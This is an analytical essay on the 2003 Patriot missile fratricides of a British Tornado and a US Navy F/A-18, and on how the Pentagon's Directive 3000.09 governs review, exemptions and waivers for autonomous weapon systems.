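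A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted cabin where two soldiers sit at screens. The computer sorts the objects the radar detects into categories such as aircraft, ballistic missile and anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. The classification is based on an object's flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an electronic request to identify itself. One soldier selects the object's symbol with a joystick to start checking whether the object is friend or foe, and the officer in the other seat decides what to do about it. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

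*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode. Under Directive 3000.09, issued nine years after the invasion, Patriot in automatic mode is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. The directive exempts defensive systems of this kind from senior review.

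John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. An engineer at the contractor told him that the company had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard. The United States briefly deployed Safeguard in the 1970s to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where very few friendly aircraft fly. Patriot works much lower, in crowded skies, and Hawley found the automatic mode's rules too "brittle" to handle ambiguous cases reliably. They also gave the crew few chances to intervene. When the Army first fielded Patriot, its guidance to units was not to use the automatic mode.

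That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic to engage Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles because an interception involved too many steps for people to direct in the time available. An Iraqi missile might travel at up to three times the speed of sound, or about a kilometre a second, so a crew that first saw one 60 kilometres away would have about a minute.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, reported that Patriot's role in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no air defence role, so crews were not assigned to shoot at aircraft, although they could fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile. But applying these orders depended on what the target was, and in practice the software classified it.

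### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification request and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired. The missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing both men aboard instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

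The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. Patriot's computer used criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles that were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. If the Patriot crew had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, without focusing on how to spot false alarms.

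Both the Tornado and the Patriot battery had problems with their identification equipment. In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ground system sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. Ground crew checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF system, Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator checked his switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft replied to any signal during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought this might have made the codes harder to obtain.

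Early press accounts blamed the Tornado's dead crew for failing to switch on their IFF (identification friend or foe), but the British board cleared them. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board's list of contributory factors is longer and more convincing. Five of its eight factors concern the Patriot battery and its rules.

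### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a further check before a battery fired. Hawley recounts that they ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. No battery could fire until someone returned its launchers to ready.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was returning from a bombing mission near Karbala in an F/A-18. UPI (2003) reported that in his last message home he had named American Patriots among his main worries. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who had travelled with the Patriot battalion involved until shortly before the incident, used Army sources to reconstruct what happened on the ground in *Blue On Blue* (2004). Screens in the battalion's Echo Battery showed a ballistic missile launched from inside Iraq and predicted to hit the battery. Other batteries appeared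 to be tracking it too, and battalion headquarters confirmed the track.

An officer at headquarters then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley believes that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. Two missiles launched, and White was killed. The standby order was supposed to add a human decision before firing, but it meant that an officer could fire the missiles by giving a routine instruction, without realising he was doing so.

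Accounts of the incident conflict. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command concluded that two batteries and the headquarters all mistook White's jet for a missile and reinforced one another's confidence, and that the headquarters ordered the launch. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference with the radar produced a false missile track. In his account, the interceptor reached the area, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18 by bad luck. He also reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missiles in flight. Central Command said that no discipline was warranted.

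The battalion's electronic recorders, which were designed to keep the kind of log that overseers need, might have settled the matter, but Riggs found that none had been working. Soldiers had complained about them for some time, but spares were short and the Army had not kept them in repair.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine reports without checking it against other evidence, and to miss problems that the machine does not report. An air defence crew would be prone to it because the machine is usually right, checking takes time, and the job is mostly waiting. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked the laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

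The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley. In 1992 he had written a paper warning the Army against relying on the automatic mode, and he had argued the point without success with the people who developed the system and its training. The Army Research Institute published his *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* in 1994, so the subject was in the Army's own literature. Meanwhile the Army reduced the experience level of its Patriot crews and the training they received. That training consisted largely of what the Army's board of inquiry later called "rote drills", and it aimed more to certify soldiers for duty than to teach them when to doubt what the screen showed. After the war Hawley gave the 1992 paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, and a warrant officer from the investigating team told him that it had predicted everything that happened.

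The Defense Science Board's task force broadly agreed with Hawley. It found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach that would suit a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days of war, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. Because about 60 batteries were watching those flights, the task force estimated that there could have been millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

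Patriot's error rate differs greatly depending on whether it is measured against sorties flown or targets engaged. Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets over 41,000 sorties, or about one for every 20,000. But they engaged only 11 targets, nine missiles and those two jets, so 18 per cent of their targets were friendly. Testing a system mainly against incoming missiles would not reveal this, because the result depends on how many friendly aircraft are in the sky.

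I doubt, though, that bias explains everything.

Riggs reports that the radars produced hundreds of false missile tracks during the deployment, and crews let nearly all of them pass. The track that led to White's death stood out because it looked unlike any earlier false one and because other stations seemed to confirm it. That confirmation was weaker evidence than it appeared, because Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could generate "ghost tracks" of missiles between them, as Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing*. Several stations add little protection if they share a source of error, as with the two nuclear launch officers who believe the same forged message.

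The crew also had sound reasons to fire on weak evidence. Intelligence briefings had predicted chemical attacks around Karbala. If a real missile would have killed 20 soldiers and a mistaken shot one pilot, then, as in the earlier threshold example, firing would lose fewer lives on average whenever the chance of a real missile exceeded about 5 per cent (1 in 21). A crew that thoroughly distrusted its screen might still have fired, so teaching scepticism will help little unless crews also have a quick way to check what the screen shows.

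The crew could have pressed a tab on the console to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but Riggs's sources say that the missiles launched before anyone could look. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery also saw the symbol for White's lead aircraft change to a missile. Its officers had an order to launch, but they had more time, so they examined the flight data first and held fire. The next day Echo Battery saw 15 missiles on its screens at once and did not shoot at any of them.

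Ding is less hopeful about what better crews could achieve, because the faulty identification left the crews so little time and information. Alpha Battery's restraint suggests that he slightly underestimates what crews can do, though he is right about how little time they had.

### Where the warnings stopped

Most of the faults behind the two shootdowns were known to somebody before the aircraft were lost.

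| Fault | Who knew beforehand | What happened to the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 4 IFF performed poorly | Participants in many training exercises | Nobody produced a robust fix |
| The software could take aircraft for anti-radiation missiles | Army testers | The Army neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it |
| Radars showed false ballistic missiles | A battery in Jordan, then crews and contractor staff in Kuwait | Units in Kuwait did not get the Jordan findings, and pilots got no warning |
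| Crews relied too much on automatic mode | Hawley and the developers he warned | The Army kept to its course |
| The Tornado's IFF could lose power without a cockpit warning | Apparently nobody | The RAF recommended a better warning afterwards |

Only the last of these was a surprise. The cause of the ghost tracks may also have been unknown, since an on-site trainer from the contractor, Raytheon, could not reproduce them. But people in the battalion knew the tracks existed. Riggs was in its operations centre in Kuwait before the invasion when a Raytheon employee burst in shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told him that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. An officer was writing daily reports on the problem and said they went to higher command. Riggs saw no change in the rules of engagement as a result.

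An internal Army report, which the Fort Bliss website posted by mistake in November 2003, acknowledged that sharing the experience in Jordan could have reduced the problem. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, complained that the Army had never told the Navy or the Air Force what its radars were doing. The pilots had the most to gain from raising an alarm but did not know enough to do so. Riggs knew, but the ground rules for embedded reporters barred him from reporting it at the time.

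Ding traces the problem further back, to how the Army bought the software. In 1985 Raytheon won a contract to modernise it and worked in a fixed sequence, from requirements through design to testing. Soldiers tried the system near the end, when changing the basic design was no longer practical. Ding also notes that military officers usually staff accident inquiries and tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials.

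The Army had adopted the automatic mode deliberately, and its own tests had exposed one of the faults, so its part in this was not drift. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that the IFF problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. The position of civilian leaders is harder to judge, because the published findings do not trace any of the warnings to a named civilian. Congress had some notice, since its auditors at the General Accounting Office had reported in earlier years that the Army went ahead with Patriot production despite major problems in tests. But those reports do not show that a defence secretary or a committee chair knew about false missiles over Kuwait. Drift is the better description of the civilian leaders' part, though they had reason to ask more questions than they seem to have asked.

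### Whether the missiles required it

Patriot's defenders can point to its record against Iraqi ballistic missiles. Batteries engaged all nine that threatened defended areas. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. A Central Command spokeswoman told Arms Control Today that batteries did not engage six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*).

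Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information was less impressed in *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003). She pointed out that the missiles Iraq fired were slower and easier to intercept than the Scuds of 1991, and that Patriot could not cope with Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The task force conceded that the targets were relatively slow, but noted that they were still fairly demanding because they had a short range and had to be intercepted high up in case they carried chemicals.

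The need to stop ballistic missiles does little to excuse the loss of the Tornado. The crew fired at what it took to be an anti-radiation missile, so criteria matched to Iraq's actual arsenal could have spared the aircraft without preventing any ballistic missile interceptions. That need is a stronger excuse in White's case, where the screen showed a ballistic missile seconds from impact.

After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing at anything, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Hawley thinks this in effect took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of them. Hawley accepts that a crew trying to approve every shot would be overwhelmed by a large salvo, and that near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary in that case.

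Automation is justified against a mass attack, but the Army was using a mode designed for one during a month when real missiles came a few at a time. The Army had few options between full automation and manual approval. The task force recommended more operator control over major actions, but it also expected future wars to bring missile and aircraft attacks at the same time, which is when operators would have the least time to use that control.

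By Hawley's account in 2017, the Army had accepted that the Patriot system could be wrong, added oversight to the firing decision and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. The Air Force still held authority over Patriot shots. But training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the test script.

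For roughly 20 years, the rules had also required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot, but nobody had clearly defined the phrase. In Hawley's experience, the requirement had little effect on how the Army developed or used these systems. Officials would say they met it even if that meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

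## Directive 3000.09: what the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, was its first policy on autonomy in weapons. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted it, and Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed it. The directive used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead of the "positive human control" that had meant so little for Patriot. The Pentagon also left the new phrase undefined, but this time it added a review by senior officials.

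The Pentagon must update, renew or cancel its directives every ten years. Michael Horowitz's policy office rewrote Directive 3000.09, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Horowitz told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). That is broadly fair, although a few changes of a word or two matter a good deal. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the 2023 version was still in force in June 2026, although President Donald Trump had by then ordered another update.

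A directive is an order from the top of the department to everyone in it. Congress does not vote on it, and a deputy secretary can replace it.

### Which weapons need senior approval

An office developing a new weapon must first determine whether the directive applies. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, lethal or not, from design to use. It excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually (by laser or wire, for instance), mines, unexploded ordnance, and anything that is not a weapon system. The degree of autonomy does not explain these exclusions, since mines are on the list even though they detonate under whoever steps on them, with no operator involved.

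The office must then decide whether the weapon is autonomous, which depends on whether it can select and engage targets by itself, not on whether it uses artificial intelligence. Gregory Allen gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone several decades old, in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The Harpy can circle an area for up to nine hours until it detects radar emissions that match its stored library, and then it attacks the source. It is autonomous even though ordinary software is enough for this. A hypersonic missile that used machine learning only to fly more efficiently would not be autonomous.

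With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The 2012 version did not define the term. Under the 2023 version, a particular formation of tanks qualifies, but a particular model of tank does not. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls this the most significant clarification in the document. Without this clarification, an office could send a weapon to destroy every tank of a certain model and argue that the operator had selected the group.

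An autonomous weapon needs senior approval unless its intended use fits one of the exemptions in paragraph 1.2.d:

- 1.2.d(1) exempts semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
- 1.2.d(2) exempts operator-supervised weapons for the local defence of bases, or of ships, vehicles and aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous.
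- 1.2.d(3) exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels.
- 1.2.d(4) exempts autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack.

The last three cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. But an aircraft is equipment even with a crew inside, so this limit protects people less than it seems to. The Tornado and the F/A-18 that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003 were both materiel targets.

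Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, defends the exemption for defensive weapons, arguing that militaries have used them for decades and that existing procedures keep them safe. Patriot's history is a reason to doubt the second point, since those procedures did not correct a software fault that Army testers had found. An exempt weapon must still go through the directive's testing, and the service that owns it must train operators to understand its limitations, but the directive doesn't require any senior civilian to check that the training has happened.

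Under the 2012 version, an office could take a weapon through the whole purchasing process without anyone asking whether it needed the review. The 2023 version requires the under secretary for acquisition to make offices document why a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a box to check.

The office filling in that box knows more about the weapon than anyone above it, though perhaps less than the contractor, and it has the most to lose from a finding that the weapon needs senior approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) observes that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. So senior officials depend on their agents to tell them which weapons they should review.

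### What the approving officials must verify

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the armed forces. Before the weapon is fielded, three officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The under secretaries are civilian appointees, so the uniformed military cannot approve a weapon on its own.

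For the largest programmes, formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B. For others, it begins once the technology has matured and the preliminary design review is complete. Horowitz stresses that research, prototyping and early experiments before that point need no senior approval. The 2023 version also defines fielding to include the operational use of a prototype, so a service cannot avoid the second approval by calling a weapon it uses in war an experiment.

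In the first round the officials are looking at a design and a set of plans. They must verify that:

- commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force;
- the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area that commanders and operators intend, or else stop or ask an operator;
- the targeting logic and the planned way of using the weapon account for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target;
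- the design minimises failures and their consequences;
- there are plans to test the weapon under realistic conditions;
- there are plans to follow the department's principles for AI, if the weapon uses it;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

To pass the second round of review, before fielding, a weapon must have gone through tests that include possible enemy interference. The tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Operators must have adequate training and controls they can readily understand. Somebody must be monitoring for changes in the surroundings, the data or the way units use the weapon that could make it fail. Lawyers must have finished a full legal review. The 2012 version of the directive had 11 requirements over the two rounds, and the 2023 version has 14.

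None of these requirements sets a numerical limit, such as a maximum error rate. A new sentence in the directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The research chief is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Without those thresholds, the three officials have to decide what is acceptable, mostly from evidence supplied by people who want the weapon approved.

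The 2023 version created the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, which prepares the officials for a review. If a service asks, the group also advises whether a weapon needs a review and what problems might come up. Its members represent the three under secretaries, the Pentagon's general counsel, its chief AI officer, its director of operational testing and several parts of the Joint Staff. All must be federal employees or serving members of the military, which excludes contractors.

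The working group makes no decisions, and the directive gives it no power to search for weapons that a service has not brought to it. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, it does not provide "police patrol" oversight, and it provides only weak "fire alarm" oversight because the people best placed to alert it are those who would have to undergo the review. It is still useful to an office that wants to comply. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, hopes that it will make the process clearer and get senior officials the evidence they need, in a department concerned about its shortage of technical expertise.

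The reviewers must check AI weapons against the department's Responsible AI strategy, which the chief AI officer oversees. In October 2026 Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that this officer faced problems with staffing and collaboration. The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

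### What a waiver removes

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Scharre calls this provision an "escape clause" and notes that it has become easier to use. The 2012 version allowed the under secretary for policy, the acquisition chief *and* the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to request a waiver. The 2023 version uses *or*, so any one of four officials can request one without the others' agreement. The vice chairman, a serving officer, can therefore ask to waive a review in which civilians have two of the three votes, although a civilian decides whether to grant the request.

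The directive does not define urgent military need. It sets no expiry date for a waiver and does not require anyone to carry out the missed review later. (A law passed since then requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers.)

A waiver applies only to the senior approvals and the list of things the officials must verify. The service must still design the weapon to allow for human judgment, test it, train its operators and review its legality. The 2012 version expressly protected the legal review from a waiver. The 2023 version dropped that protection, but paragraph 2.9.c separately requires each service to conduct legal reviews of the weapons it buys. On a plain reading, a waiver could still remove the duty to complete that review in coordination with the general counsel before fielding the weapon.

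A waived weapon is thus subject to nearly all the same rules as a reviewed one, but the service that wants the weapon judges its own compliance. By granting the waiver, the deputy secretary gives up much of the monitoring. If the weapon later does something the deputy secretary would not have accepted, it will be hard to call that drift, since the deputy secretary waived the review that could have revealed the problem.

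### Changes after approval

Engineers keep changing a weapon's software after it enters service, so an approval can quickly go out of date. The directive's 2023 version requires a new senior review if a change to the algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures is so substantial that it takes the weapon outside what officials approved. Kahn points out that adding an autonomous mode to an existing weapon also triggers a review, unless an exemption applies, even if units have used the weapon for years. Human Rights Watch thinks this may answer an old complaint that the first armed drones escaped proper review because they had entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft.

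In 2022, Allen asked whether the services would have to repeat the whole review every time they retrained a machine-learning model on new data. He worried that this would make approval, already hard to get, impossible, and suggested that officials approve the retraining process in advance. Under the 2023 version, the need for another review depends on how broadly officials word their first approval. If they approve a drone for attacking armoured vehicles in the desert, they will have to review it again when the Army wants to use it in a forest, but if they approve it for attacking armoured vehicles without mentioning terrain, they may never learn of the new use. Eisenhower had the same difficulty with predelegation, since the wording of his instructions determined how much a commander could do without asking him.

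Smaller changes still need testing. In the directive, a weapon's *operating state* is the condition it is in, such as searching, tracking or firing, and a *state transition matrix* is a table of the moves the weapon can make from one state to another. A weapon with four states has a table of 16 entries. A software update could make a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous by changing only one entry, so that the weapon can pass from tracking to firing without an operator's consent. Under the directive, changes to the table "may require" a new operational test of the whole system, and the director of operational testing decides whether they do.

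The earlier example of a commander who lowered a weapon's confidence threshold from 90 to 75 per cent shows a gap in these rules. He has not clearly changed the algorithm, the mission, the environment or the type of target. A separate paragraph requires commanders to use weapons consistently with their testing and approval, so he has broken the directive if the testers certified the weapon only at 90 per cent, but not if they certified it at any setting from 70 per cent up. Either way, the Pentagon will not know he lowered the threshold unless the monitoring regime records the setting.

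### Four weapons and the rules that apply to them

| Weapon | What settles its status | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot has chosen | Semi-autonomous under the glossary; exempt under 1.2.d(1) | No |
| A ship's supervised gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Operator-supervised autonomous; exempt under 1.2.d(2)(b) | No |
| A drone that hunts people with no radio link | Autonomous; fits no exemption, so 1.2.c and section 4 apply | Yes, twice |
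| Separate software that recommends targets to a headquarters | Not a weapon system; excluded by 1.1.b(7) | No |

The directive's glossary includes "fire and forget" missiles among semi-autonomous weapons if crews use tactics that maximise the probability that the only targets in the seeker's field of view when it switches on are those the operator selected. The directive does not specify how high that probability must be.

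The classification becomes harder if the target moves. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. At 30 kilometres an hour, each could have gone 10 kilometres in any direction, so they might be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres, perhaps mixed with tanks that were never part of the formation. If the drones search that area for individual tanks, they are looking for a type of target, as an autonomous weapon does under the 2023 definition. But the operator did select a particular formation, and the directive does not specify how long that selection remains valid.

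A defensive gun on a crewed ship is an easy case. The US Navy has used one, the Phalanx, since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly and switches it to automatic when there are too many incoming threats for a human to track. Putting the same gun on an uncrewed boat would have needed senior approval under the 2012 directive. The 2023 version exempts it under paragraph 1.2.d(3), which, as Scharre notes, lacks the limits in the paragraph before it. The gun need not be for local defence, and the attack need not be fast or large. The directive doesn't specify how far from the boat, or how early, the gun may fire and still count as "defending" it.

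The gun on the uncrewed boat is also hard to supervise. An operator must be able to stop an operator-supervised weapon before it does unacceptable damage. A sailor on a crewed ship can walk over and shut the gun down, but the operator of an uncrewed boat depends on a radio link that an enemy will try to jam. The 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from picking new targets if communications failed, but had no such rule for other weapons. The 2023 version has no such rule for any weapon. A jammed weapon that started choosing its own targets would arguably no longer fit its exemption, but an inquiry would have to decide that afterwards.

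The directive does not ban drones that hunt people, the sort of weapon most people have in mind when they talk about killer robots. The three officials would have to verify that such a drone's targeting logic accounted for bystanders and that the drone kept to a set time and area. If it could not keep to those limits, it would have to stop, because without a communications link it could not ask an operator. Lawyers would also have to find it consistent with the law of war. Horowitz thinks it would be much harder to show that a weapon could judge whether a particular person was a combatant than that it could recognise an enemy ship or plane. He is surely right, and under the current rules honest testing should stop many such drones. But the officials could still approve one, and the deputy secretary could waive the review.

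A service might also avoid the review by fielding the drone as semi-autonomous. According to Just Security, the Altius 600 and 700 drones made by the American company Anduril could plausibly carry out a whole attack themselves, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision to engage. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on whether the weapon has a mode in which it is *intended* to work autonomously. The directive does not settle whether a weapon is exempt if its software could work autonomously but its manual tells crews not to let it. A commander who wanted to remove the operator would first need senior approval, but the change might take only an update, and the commander would be the one to know about it.

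Whether the directive covers software that recommends targets depends on where the software runs. The glossary lists identifying potential targets, ranking them and pointing them out to operators among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, so software that does this inside a drone must go through the directive's testing. If the same code runs on a computer at headquarters and sends a list of targets to a pilot, it is probably not part of a "weapon system", a term the directive leaves to the Pentagon's general dictionary. In that case, neither the testing rules nor the rest of the directive applies. Just Security doubts that the current categories can accommodate AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action, and calls for the definitions to be revised.

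The 2023 wording also makes this harder. The 2012 directive defined "target selection" as the *determination* that a target was to be engaged, while the 2023 version defines it as the *identification* of a target for engagement. Determining sounds like deciding, as a human does when approving a name on a list, whereas identifying is closer to what the software does when it puts the name there. The rest of the glossary suggests that the drafters still meant the human's decision, since it allows semi-autonomous weapons to identify potential targets as long as an operator decides which to select.

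### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an attack. Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, described a similar limit as "well within our current policies". Allen, who quotes both men, says there is no such requirement. The drone defences that Pelini believed the directive prohibited did not even need the senior review.

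The confusion persisted in June 2026, when a Pentagon official told NOTUS that, according to the directive, the military has always kept a human operator "in the loop" when it uses autonomous systems. That phrase does not appear in the directive, and Horowitz writes that his office left it out on purpose.

The directive requires that weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this means that a human must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The judgment can come entirely before the first shot. For the Phalanx gun, Horowitz says the judgment lies in the commander's authorisation to use it and the operator's decision to switch it to automatic. The gun then fires without anyone approving each engagement.

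Horowitz also considers a harder case, a future missile that a pilot launches where communications are jammed. The missile uses a vision algorithm to find a target and cannot be recalled. In his view, the commander who authorised force and the pilot who launched the missile supply the human judgment. Even if he is right, unless the pilot selected a particular target or group, the missile is autonomous and would still need the three officials' approval.

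He also imagines a second generation of the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside a human pilot. A commander sends them to destroy enemy bombers, and they fire when they identify one. The commander's one decision covers every bomber the jets find. Horowitz is warier of an autonomous tank, which would meet much more varied circumstances and targets. He expects it to have closer human oversight and a narrower mission, because he thinks autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield.

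The Pentagon has reasonable grounds for not requiring approval of each shot. A crew facing a salvo of missiles has no time to approve each one, and even an ordinary guided missile can't be recalled after launch. The American government has also opposed the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners prefer, because it believes many existing weapons would fail that test.

But the standard lets commanders decide, within the law and the rules of engagement, where the weapon operates, for how long, against what, and how much an operator supervises it. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements in a way "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and it defines an unintended engagement as one that commanders or operators did not intend. The commander who prefers 75 per cent to 90 gets the engagements he intends, so by this measure his weapon is working well,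 even if the defence secretary would be appalled. The secretary's preferences affect how the weapon is used only if somebody writes them into the rules of engagement or an approving official raises them.

Horowitz complains, fairly, that the misunderstanding about a human in the loop discourages officers from developing useful weapons that the policy permits. It also creates a more basic problem for oversight, because it misleads the people who are supposed to supervise those officers. A senator who believes that a human approves every shot has little reason to ask who chose the settings for weapons that fire without that approval.

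### Where the directive stops

The directive's strictest requirements apply before a weapon reaches the troops. After that, commanders must use it with "appropriate care", follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and use it only for the purposes for which the department tested and approved it. Most of these duties already applied to every weapon. The directive does not require commanders to tell Washington when they switch a weapon to automatic, or how often their operators stop an engagement. The director of operational testing can order data collection after fielding, which might reveal some of this, but its purpose is to check whether the weapon still works.

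Human Rights Watch points out that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in American drone strikes, or to the use of autonomous weapons by police and border forces. Within the Pentagon, the directive excludes cyberspace capabilities. It also gives the president and the defence secretary no role in approving a weapon. They can ask about one, but the procedure does not require officials to bring it to them.

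### The critics and the drafters

Human Rights Watch reviewed the 2023 version with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and called it "an inadequate response" to the risks of autonomous weapons. The group's objections are easier to judge when the 2023 version is compared with the earlier text.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Military approver | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice chairman |
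| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on each engagement | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from review | Those protecting crewed sites and platforms on the spot | Also those placed away from the people they protect, and those defending uncrewed vehicles |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not pick new targets | No specific rule |
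| Modified weapons | No list of changes that require another review | Listed changes require one if substantial |
| Who requests a waiver | Three officials, joined by "and" | Any one of four |

Some of Human Rights Watch's complaints are weak. The group disliked that "will" had replaced "shall", but the Pentagon's style guide forbids "shall", as an official there explained. The group also feared that a new definition of "unintended engagement" would ignore unintended harm to civilians from an attack on the right target. The official replied that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The new definition still expressly includes unacceptable collateral damage.

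The complaint about "sufficient confidence" is stronger, because the directive does not say how much confidence is sufficient, and different people would set different levels. The new phrase is still more accurate than the old one, since no test can ensure that a weapon will always work. Human Rights Watch is also right that the waiver is broad, that nobody has defined an appropriate level of judgment, and that the policy permits weapons that target people. The group wants to ban those weapons and any that operate without meaningful human control.

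Scharre defends the new text mainly for its clarity. He told Breaking Defense that the old directive required a review without explaining how to start one, so an officer did not know whom to approach. The new one names an office to receive requests, provides a flowchart and defines its main terms. He also argues that the new limits on time and area rule out any weapon that could roam and attack indefinitely. Scharre and Horowitz are both defending documents they worked on, although Scharre is candid in his notes about where the wording has softened.

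Horowitz describes the review as a "simple checklist" drawn mostly from rules that every weapon must meet anyway, and says it places no undue burden on a service. Allen calls the same process "incredibly rigorous" and says each item requires considerable evidence. Both can be right, because a requirement can be simple to state but hard to prove. But Allen's best evidence of rigour was that by 2022 no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through the review. That could equally mean that officers like Pelini thought such weapons were forbidden, or that their services classified everything as exempt.

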